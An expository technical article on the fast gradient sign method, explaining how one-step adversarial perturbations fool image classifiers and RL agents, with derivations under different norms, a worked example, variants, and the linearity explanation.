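# The fast gradient sign method: one-step adversarial attacks on classifiers and on the observations of reinforcement learning agents

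## Adversarial examples, norm balls and input gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that an image classifier now labels as something else. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of the simplest ways to make such inputs. A single computation finds whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, and the attacker then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that does. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method for image classifiers. Other researchers later applied it to reinforcement learning, where the attacker alters the observations that an agent (a program that learns to act by trial and error) receives, but not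 the environment itself.

### The loss and its two gradients

A classifier takes an input x, assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of classes, and chooses the class with the highest probability. For an image, x is a long list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes that much of this research uses, has 32 × 32 pixels per picture and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier's adjustable numbers are its weights, written θ.

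A loss function measures how wrong the classifier is on one labelled example. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

J(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x),

where y is the correct class and p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to it. A probability of 0.9 for the right answer costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6.

Each training step moves the weights θ slightly against the weight gradient ∇θJ, which has one derivative per weight, to reduce the loss J. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the image. The result is the input gradient ∇ₓJ, which for a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 derivatives, one per colour value. If one of them is +2, raising that colour value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers of a network, computes both gradients, so an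 attacker who has the model can use the same algorithm as training. For a linear score w·x, the derivative with respect to the weights is the image x, and the derivative with respect to the image is w.

### Measuring a small change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that the model misclassifies and that lies within a small distance ε of the natural input x. Most papers also require that the model classify x correctly. The difference δ = x′ − x is called the perturbation, and ε is called the attacker's budget.

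The distance is nearly always a norm of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. They can disagree wildly about the same CIFAR-10 picture:

| Norm of δ | Every value changes by 8/255 | One value goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest change) | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean length) | 1.74 | 1 |
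| ℓ1 (sum of changes) | 96.4 | 1 |

A small change to every pixel of an image has a small ℓ∞ norm but a large ℓ1 norm, so the choice of norm affects what an attack looks like. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) write that attacks under ℓ2 or ℓ∞ slightly change all the pixels, which resembles blur, while attacks under ℓ1 heavily change a few pixels, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise.

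An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call this budget the most common setting for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the RobustBench leaderboard ranks models at 4/255.

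All the images within the budget make up the norm ball around x. Under ℓ∞ the "ball" is really a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and if we count only whole-number colour values it holds up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits. The attacker wants the one with the highest loss:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ball around an input contains too many perturbed inputs to try them all. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to choose one, adding ε times the gradient's sign to the original input in a single step.

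### Does the ball contain what looks the same?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the ℓ∞ norm from the limited precision of imaging hardware. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to them. The argument is sound, but it only covers budgets smaller than one such step. A budget of eight steps, or 8/255, relies instead on people still seeing the same thing in the picture, which is an empirical claim about human vision that holds only roughly.

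A norm ball can exclude changes that people don't notice and include changes that they do. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that shifting a picture by one pixel is invisible to people but can fall outside the ball, while noise on a smooth, even surface can be obvious but fall inside it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured both problems in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Two CIFAR-10 pictures that still resembled their originals after a small rotation and shift differed from them in at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values, with a largest single change of at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. To test the other direction, they recruited 399 people online. When they altered about 4% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, choosing the pixels to mislead people as well as the network, participants gave the right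 digit only 3% of the time. This shows that a change with a small norm can mislead people, but Sharif and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that ordinary attacks, which target only the network, are visible.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a reason to prefer ℓ∞ to other norms, using MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale digits. He searched for the closest pairs of different digits and found a 7 and a 9 only 19.9 apart in ℓ1. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 moves it 78.4 in ℓ1 but leaves it legible, so an ℓ1 ball around the 7 large enough to include this harmless change also includes the 9. In ℓ∞ the same two digits are 0.996 apart, almost the maximum. Goodfellow acknowledges that other examples favour other norms. Based on experiments with people, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) cautions against all the pixel norms and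 the obvious replacements, such as a standard index of structural similarity and distances measured inside a deep network.

The mismatch matters in practice once models get good. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 and collected the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that it got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered images. By their count, 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. If people get everything right that the model got right, the average human score on the full attacked set is about 90%. Three labellers from the project are a small sample, but I expect any larger study to find some such images, given what Sharif and colleagues had already shown.

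Researchers still use the norm ball, mostly because it is precise. Carlini and colleagues call the setting "highly limited" but defend its use. They argue that a model that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, although a model that passes this test may still fail against realistic attacks.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A budget is one part of a threat model, which is a description of an attacker's abilities, knowledge and goals. All the attacks here happen after training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) distinguish such attacks from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data.

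In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may only be able to send inputs and observe the outputs. Such an attacker can train a substitute model and craft adversarial examples against it, which may also fool the target, an effect known as transfer. Biggio and Roli object to describing black-box attackers as having no knowledge, since anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker when evaluating a defence, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

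Attackers also differ in their goals. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as success, so the attacker raises the loss on the correct label y. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t lowers the loss on t instead, which is called a targeted attack. The goal depends on the application. For example, someone hiding malware wants the model to label it "harmless".

### Before the one-step attack

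Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past a linear filter. For some years, researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had worked on 0.025% of the files, and they attributed this low rate to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli argue instead that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for this one.

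A better attack followed the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013), which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote. The attack starts with a malicious file and a classifier's score g(x), which is positive for "malicious". It computes the gradient of g with respect to the file's features, takes a small step that lowers the score, and pulls the result back if it exceeds a maximum distance from the original. It repeats these steps until the score stops falling. The features were counts of keywords in the PDF, and the attacker could only add keywords, because deleting content risks breaking the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier. An attacker who lacked access to the model and trained a substitute on 100 samples did only slightly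 worse.

Neural networks at first appeared much more robust in these experiments, partly because the attack was weak. The score was nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled at the start. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, many more attacks on the networks succeeded.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at the same phenomenon from another side. They wanted to understand what deep networks learn, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for what they found. Their attack was targeted: for an image x and a chosen wrong class t, find the smallest δ in ℓ2 such that the model assigns x + δ to t and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Since that problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a compromise instead,

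c‖δ‖ + J(θ, x + δ, t),

with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses successive gradients to estimate how a function curves. The constant c sets the price of a large change. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains, the attacker has to search over c as well to find the smallest change that works. So a single adversarial example takes several optimisation runs, each with many gradient computations, and this made the method too expensive to use routinely inside training.

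The attack worked on every network tested. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. Random noise did far less damage. MNIST digits with so much noise that people could hardly read them still got the right label 51% of the time, whereas the barely altered adversarial digits never did.

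More surprisingly, adversarial examples made for one network could also fool another trained on entirely different images. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network on each half. Adversarial examples for the first network caused a 5.9% error rate on the second, not far above the 2.2% to 2.6% from random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally large noise.

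Szegedy and colleagues tentatively proposed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image. Later accounts often say instead that this early work blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the speculation of the time that way before rejecting it in favour of a linear explanation. The results of Szegedy and colleagues were already hard to reconcile with nonlinearity as the full explanation, because the plain linear classifiers they tested also had adversarial examples.

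### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Salvatore and colleagues define the ideal version as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces an error. Computing this for an ordinary deep network is infeasible because it would require searching the whole ball, so researchers report accuracy under the attacks they ran. The reported figure is an upper bound on the ideal one, since a stronger attack could find errors that these attacks missed.

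A network with high clean accuracy can have no robust accuracy. One standard CIFAR-10 network in the study by Salvatore and colleagues has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best model from Bartoldson and colleagues, which they trained on attacked images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Both robust figures come from AutoAttack, which *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) describes as an ensemble of four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent (PGD, many small gradient steps that stay inside the ball), a search for the smallest successful change, and a random search that needs no gradients. Bartoldson and colleagues note that robust accuracy tends to be about one percentage point higher when measured with 40 steps of PGD alone, and the difference can be far larger with a weak attack.

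Robust accuracy depends just as much on the attack budget ε. At ε = 0, it equals clean accuracy. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can beat guessing. Robust accuracy at any budget in between is one point on a curve. Biggio and Roli warn that the curves of two classifiers can cross, so that the one that is more accurate on clean images becomes less accurate under attack. Current papers therefore report the test conditions. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists clean accuracy, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack for each of its four main ImageNet models, using the same 1,000 images throughout and a budget of 4/255 for both attacks.

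FGSM is the standard example of an attack that can't support a claim of robustness on its own. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow himself, write that it "was never intended to be a strong attack" and that many defences stop it almost perfectly. They advise against ever using it as the only test.

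## How the one-step sign attack is built

FGSM avoids searching the norm ball by replacing the loss with a linear approximation, whose maximum over the ball has an exact formula.

### From the loss to a linear problem

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) and d for the number of input values. For a small perturbation δ, the first-order Taylor expansion of the loss is

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

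where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d. The attacker can't change the loss on the original image, J(θ, x, y), so only the second term matters:

maximise g·δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The approximation drops terms of order ε² and higher. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) includes a short proof that the one-step attacks under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 reach the highest loss in the ball to within an error of order ε². When ε is small enough, halving it therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. The proof doesn't establish whether 8/255 is small enough for a particular deep network, so that has to be tested empirically.

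### The best step under each norm

Under ℓ∞, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other coordinates do. The attacker can therefore maximise the sum one term at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive, and when δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. Doing this for every coordinate gives FGSM:

x′ = x + ε·sign(g).

Each coordinate contributes ε|gᵢ|, so the predicted rise in loss is ε‖g‖₁. *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) derives the same result from Hölder's inequality, g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₁‖δ‖∞. The sign step attains this bound, so no other step in the ball raises the linear approximation of the loss more.

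A linear function on a cube, such as the ℓ∞ ball, always reaches its maximum at a corner. (If some derivatives are zero, several corners tie.) The cube around a CIFAR-10 picture has 2³⁰⁷² corners, a number with 925 digits, but a single gradient is enough to find the best one for the linear approximation. Each pixel value with a nonzero derivative moves by the full ε regardless of the derivative's size, so a value with a derivative of 2 moves as far as one with a derivative of 0.0001. This makes sense under ℓ∞ because the norm is the largest change to any value. Once one value has moved by ε, moving the others by ε does not increase the norm.

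Under ℓ2, the coordinates share one budget, so a large change to one leaves less for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds g·δ by ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂.

An ℓ1 constraint limits the sum of the absolute changes across all coordinates, so the attacker's best choice is to put the entire change into the coordinate with the largest derivative in absolute value. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) applies the same reasoning to optimisation, where steepest descent under ℓ1 becomes coordinate descent, which changes one coordinate at a time.

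An image value can't go below 0 or above 1, so changing one pixel can rarely use up a whole ℓ1 budget. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) push the highest-impact coordinate to its limit, then the next, until the budget runs out. *Mind the box* (2021) proves that, within these pixel limits, the best ℓ1 step changes several coordinates, and that the number depends on the gradient and the image.

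These are special cases of one formula. For any ℓp norm with p greater than 1, the best step is

δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

*On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) derives the general case with Lagrange multipliers. The exponent q − 1 controls how much the size of each derivative affects the change in its coordinate. If one derivative is 100 times another, the ℓ2 step changes the first coordinate 100 times as much as the second, and the ℓ4 step about 4.6 times as much. As p goes to infinity, the exponent falls to zero, so both coordinates change equally and the formula becomes FGSM.

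### Dual norms and matched budgets

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state that, to first order, the best attack of size ε in any norm raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm of a vector g is the largest value of g·v over all vectors v whose original norm is at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

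| Norm that limits δ | Best step | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε·sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | ε·g/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ |
| ℓ1, ignoring pixel limits | ε on the coordinate with the largest derivative, with that derivative's sign | ε‖g‖∞ |

The effect of the attack can grow with the number of input coordinates because, under an ℓ∞ constraint, their contributions add up. With random noise, these contributions mostly cancel.

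*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) says ℓ∞ is popular because it allows the widest range of perturbations for a given ε. It does allow the widest range, since a perturbation with an ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of at most ε can't change any single value by more than ε. But this also means that comparing attacks across norms at the same ε is lopsided. With an ℓ1 limit of 8/255, changing one colour value by eight steps uses up the whole limit.

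A common way to match budgets across norms is to set each budget to the norm of a change of ε in each of the d coordinates, which is ε√d for ℓ2 and εd for ℓ1. Huang and colleagues do this, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend it because it keeps the average signal-to-noise ratio constant.

Matching the budgets reverses the order of the balls, so the cube now lies inside the ℓ2 ball, and the ℓ2 ball lies inside the ℓ1 ball. On a linear model, the best ℓ1 attack is therefore at least as strong as the best ℓ2 attack, which is at least as strong as FGSM. An experiment with matched budgets, such as the one Huang and colleagues ran on Atari games, gives the ℓ1 attacker this advantage.

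### The algorithm

For an image x with values between 0 and 1 and a correct label y, FGSM has six steps:

1. Forward pass: run the model on x to get the class probabilities.
2. Loss: compute J(θ, x, y) from the probabilities and the label.
3. Backward pass: backpropagate from the loss to the image, with the weights fixed, to get g.
4. Sign: replace each derivative with +1, −1 or 0.
5. Step: multiply the signs by ε and add them to x.
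6. Clip: set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, implements the last three steps in three lines of code. It then runs the model again on the altered image to see whether the label has changed. It skips images that the model already gets wrong.

It is easy to misjudge ε because its effect depends on the scale of the input. The tutorial's program normalises images for its digit classifier by subtracting 0.1307 from each pixel and dividing by 0.3081. This doesn't affect the gradient's signs, but adding 0.1 to a normalised value changes the actual pixel by only about 0.03. Inkawhich therefore converts the image back to the 0-to-1 scale, applies the attack there, and normalises the result again. In a similar TensorFlow tutorial, *Adversarial example using FGSM*, the inputs run from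 −1 to 1 and the code clips to those limits, so an ε of 0.01 is half as large a change as on a scale from 0 to 1.

The ℓ∞ step is still optimal for the linear approximation after clipping, because each coordinate has its own range of allowed values and clipping leaves it at the best end of that range. Under ℓ2 or ℓ1, clipping after the step can remove perturbation that the attacker could have applied to other coordinates instead. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of APGD, a standard multi-step attack that ignores the pixel limits until the end. A later version of APGD for ℓ1 includes the limits in the optimisation.

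Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) write in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that FGSM needs one call to backpropagation. That means one forward and one backward pass, plus an optional forward pass to check the result. PGD with 40 steps needs 40 gradients. FGSM also has no search to tune, because the attacker chooses only ε.

### Zero gradients and rounding

Since the sign function discards magnitudes, FGSM works as well with tiny gradients as with large ones, so long as they aren't exactly zero. In PyTorch and TensorFlow, the sign of zero is zero, so a coordinate with a zero derivative doesn't change. If the whole gradient is zero, FGSM returns the original image, and the ℓ2 formula divides by zero.

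The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the model grows more confident in the right answer. For a two-class model with a score of about 17 or more, 32-bit arithmetic can round the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, which makes the computed gradient exactly zero. Adversarial examples still exist, but the attack can't find them from this gradient. The gradient is also zero for almost every input when an agent outputs a single action rather than probabilities, so Huang and colleagues convert the agent's action values into probabilities before computing the attack.

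Derivatives close to zero cause a different difficulty, because a change from slightly positive to slightly negative makes the FGSM perturbation at that coordinate jump from +ε to −ε. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) contrasts this jump with the ℓp steps for finite p, which vary continuously as the gradient approaches zero.

Saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 1/255. With ε = 8/255, rounding changes nothing, because the original values are already multiples of 1/255 and each moves by exactly eight steps. With ε = 0.01, each value should move by 2.55 steps, but rounding makes it three, which slightly exceeds ε. With ε below about 0.002, or half a step, rounding restores the original image. Huang and colleagues used ε as small as 0.001 and note that those inputs are identical to the originals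 in an 8-bit encoding. Such an attack works only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers straight into the network.

### An example by hand

Take a logistic model with four inputs. It computes a score z = w·x + b, and the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a positive score means a positive label. Let

w = (0.8, −0.6, 0.4, −0.2), b = 0, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6),

with the positive class correct and ε = 0.2. The score is 0.40 − 0.12 + 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.32, which gives a probability of 0.579 and a loss of 0.546.

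For the positive class, the input gradient is −(1 − p)w, where p is the probability. Here it is −0.421w, or about (−0.337, 0.252, −0.168, 0.084). Its signs are (−1, +1, −1, +1), so FGSM lowers the first and third inputs by 0.2 and raises the other two by 0.2:

x′ = (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8).

All four values are between 0 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them. The new score is 0.24 − 0.24 + 0.08 − 0.16 = −0.08, and the model now gives the wrong label. The score fell by 0.4, which is ε‖w‖₁ = 0.2 × 2.0.

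The cube has 16 corners here, few enough to check them all. Only the FGSM corner makes the score negative, so an attacker who picked a corner at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of doing so. The next best corner, which moves the last input the wrong way, gives a score of exactly zero.

The matched budgets are 0.2 × √4 = 0.4 for ℓ2 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for ℓ1.

| Attack | Altered input | Score |
|---|---|---|
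| None | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.32 |
| ℓ∞ (FGSM) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8) | −0.08 |
| ℓ2 | (0.208, 0.419, 0.254, 0.673) | −0.118 |
| ℓ1, clipped after the step | (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) | −0.08 |
| ℓ1, respecting the limits throughout | (0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) | −0.26 |

The ℓ1 attacker starts with the first input, which has the largest weight. Using the full budget of 0.8 there would lower the input from 0.5 to −0.3, but it cannot go below 0. Clipping it at 0 leaves 0.3 of the budget unused. Using that 0.3 on the second input lowers the score by a further 0.18.

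The FGSM and ℓ2 perturbations both have a Euclidean length of 0.4, but the FGSM one lowers the score by 0.4 and the ℓ2 one by about 0.438. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) describes the gain from a small step as the product of the step's length, the gradient's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Here the angle between the sign step and the gradient is about 24 degrees, so the gain is about 9% smaller than the maximum possible for a step of that length.

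Keeping the gradient's magnitudes can weaken an attack under an ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ2 step changes the first input by 0.292, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. If the attacker shrinks the step until that change is 0.2, the other inputs move by only 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The score then falls to 0.02 and the label doesn't change. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) includes this rescaled gradient among the one-step attacks it compares.

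### Why the attack is exact for a linear model

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other perturbation in the cube raises the loss more. The loss depends on x only through the score, which is linear, and for a positive example the loss always rises as the score falls. The attacker therefore only has to minimise a linear function over a cube, which the sign step does exactly. The gradient −(1 − p)w changes in length from one point to another but never in direction, so computing it again after the step would give the same direction of attack.

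Even when FGSM finds the exact worst input in the ball, the predicted rise in loss is only approximate. In the example, the predicted rise ε‖g‖₁ is 0.168, but the loss rises by 0.188, from 0.546 to 0.734. The linear approximation underestimates the rise because the loss curves upwards as the score falls.

With three or more classes, this guarantee can fail even for a linear classifier. The loss gradient combines the weight vectors of several classes in proportions that change with the probabilities, so its signs can change within the cube. Goodfellow and colleagues make the related point that usually no single perturbation aligns with the weight vectors of all the classes. In a deep network, the gradient can also change direction because the score is nonlinear.

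### One-step variants

In the targeted version, the loss on the chosen class t has to fall, so the sign in front of ε changes:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)).

In a two-class model this is the same step as before, because moving away from one class means moving towards the other. With more classes the two steps usually differ.

One common choice of t is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this choice in a multi-step attack on ImageNet, where many of the thousand classes resemble each other. An untargeted attack there may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another, whereas the least likely class for a dog might be an aeroplane. The one-step version is often called Step-LL. Another variant uses a random class as t.

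Another variant keeps the plus sign but replaces the true label y with the class that the model predicts for x, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct label. The two attacks are identical if the model classifies x correctly. If it doesn't, using the true label raises the loss further, while using the predicted label pushes the image away from the wrong class and may correct the mistake. Kurakin and colleagues recommend the predicted label for testing models trained on FGSM examples, because such a model can learn to recognise the true label from the perturbation. They also tried a step that raises the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which makes the model less certain without using a label.

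Other variants start from a random point near x. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, define R+FGSM, which first moves every coordinate up or down at random by α, where α is less than ε. It then computes the gradient at this new point x_r and takes a sign step of the remaining size:

x′ = x_r + (ε − α)·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x_r, y)).

The total change stays within ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient. Tramèr and colleagues set α to ε/2 in their ImageNet tests. The two moves then either add up to ε or cancel, so about half the coordinates stay unchanged if the random signs are unrelated to the gradient's. On a linear model, the random first move can only weaken the attack. In the example above, the average score after R+FGSM is 0.12, compared with −0.08 for FGSM. On deep networks, however, Tramèr and colleagues found that it made the one-step attack stronger,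 which they attribute to sharp curvature of the loss close to the original image.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, use a different random start for training. They draw each coordinate of the initial perturbation uniformly between −ε and ε, take a sign step of size α, and clip the total perturbation to the same range. With α = ε, many coordinates end up strictly between −ε and ε. If the gradient's signs are the same throughout the cube, coordinates move three quarters of ε in the attacker's direction on average. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proves more generally that the random start reduces the expected size of the perturbation. A larger α brings the perturbation closer to a corner of the cube, and α = 2ε always reaches one because the step is as long as the cube is wide. Wong and colleagues used α = 1.25ε, or 10/255 for a budget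 of 8/255.

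## Why one linear step can fool a deep network

FGSM is exact for a two-class linear model but only approximate for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it still works because deep networks behave almost linearly around ordinary inputs, and small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output.

### Many small changes in one sum

If the weights of a linear score w·x have average magnitude m, the sign step changes the score by εmd, which grows with the number of inputs d.

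A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 colour values. Suppose the average magnitude of the weights is 0.002 and the budget is 4/255. Each colour value then contributes about 0.00003 to the change in score, but the contributions all have the same sign and add up to 4.7. In a two-class model, that lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to about 0.07.

A linear model responds only to the part of an image that lines up with its weights, so a faint pattern that lines up well can outweigh a much stronger one that doesn't. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography".

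"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" extends the argument to deep networks by pointing to how people design them. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Designers prefer such units because gradients pass through them easily, which helps training. Designers also tune networks of older, S-shaped sigmoid units to operate mostly in the nearly straight middle of the curve. On this account, the nearly linear behavior that makes a network easy to train also makes it easy to attack.

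The argument doesn't imply that every network must be vulnerable. Unlike a linear classifier, a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still separates the classes, but ordinary training doesn't favor such functions.

### Aligned changes and random changes

The sign step moves a linear score by ε‖w‖₁. If the attacker picks +ε or −ε for each input coordinate by tossing a coin, the change in the score has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ therefore measures how much the attacker gains from knowing the gradient's signs.

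For independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, ‖w‖₁ is about dσ√(2/π) and ‖w‖₂ is about σ√d, so the ratio is √(2d/π).

| Input | d | Sign step relative to a typical random pattern |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 44 |
| Photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 310 |

With Gaussian weights, a random pattern would typically shift the score of the photograph above by 0.015 rather than 4.7. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues found that noise did so little damage compared with adversarial perturbations of similar size. The ratio of the adversarial shift to the random one depends on how evenly magnitude is distributed across the weights. It reaches its maximum of √d when all the weights have the same magnitude, and falls to 1 when only one is nonzero.

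Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, FGSM still fooled it on 86.2% of test digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

### Evidence from trained networks

If a network is nearly linear along the attack direction, its class scores should follow nearly straight lines as ε changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a maxout network trained on MNIST. They moved an image of a 4 forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten class scores before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and each wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against the earlier idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny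 scattered pockets, but a plot for one image can't show how typical the pattern is.

A radial basis function (RBF) network is far from linear. Its score for a class falls off exponentially with the squared distance from a centre, so it is confident only near that centre. FGSM still caused the RBF network to make many errors on MNIST, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on clean digits. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

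The same contrast appeared without an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted any probability above 0.5 as an error. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, a linear softmax classifier on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. These results match the argument's prediction that linear scores keep growing as an input moves away from the data.

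These experiments suggest that linearity makes models confidently wrong, but they don't isolate it as the cause. An RBF network differs from a maxout network in many ways besides linearity, and it also generalises poorly. Deeper models with quadratic units didn't isolate the cause either, because every version that resisted the attack also had a high error rate on its training set.

Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If different networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier that data would produce, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial digits made for the maxout network. When a linear softmax classifier also misclassified a digit, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network did, it chose the same wrong class 54.3% of the time.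 They concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer but not all of it.

Two other explanations did badly in tests. FGSM fooled a generative model on 97.5% of digits, though on one explanation a model that learns what real data look like should resist the attack. An average of twelve networks still failed on 91.1%, though on the other explanation averaging should remove the quirks of each network.

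### How vulnerability grows with image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the average weight m in the formula εmd shrinks as images get larger, so vulnerability grows more slowly than d. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs of its neuron, which keeps signals from exploding or fading from layer to layer. The typical weight therefore shrinks as 1/√d, and the effect of the sign step grows as ε·d/√d = ε√d.

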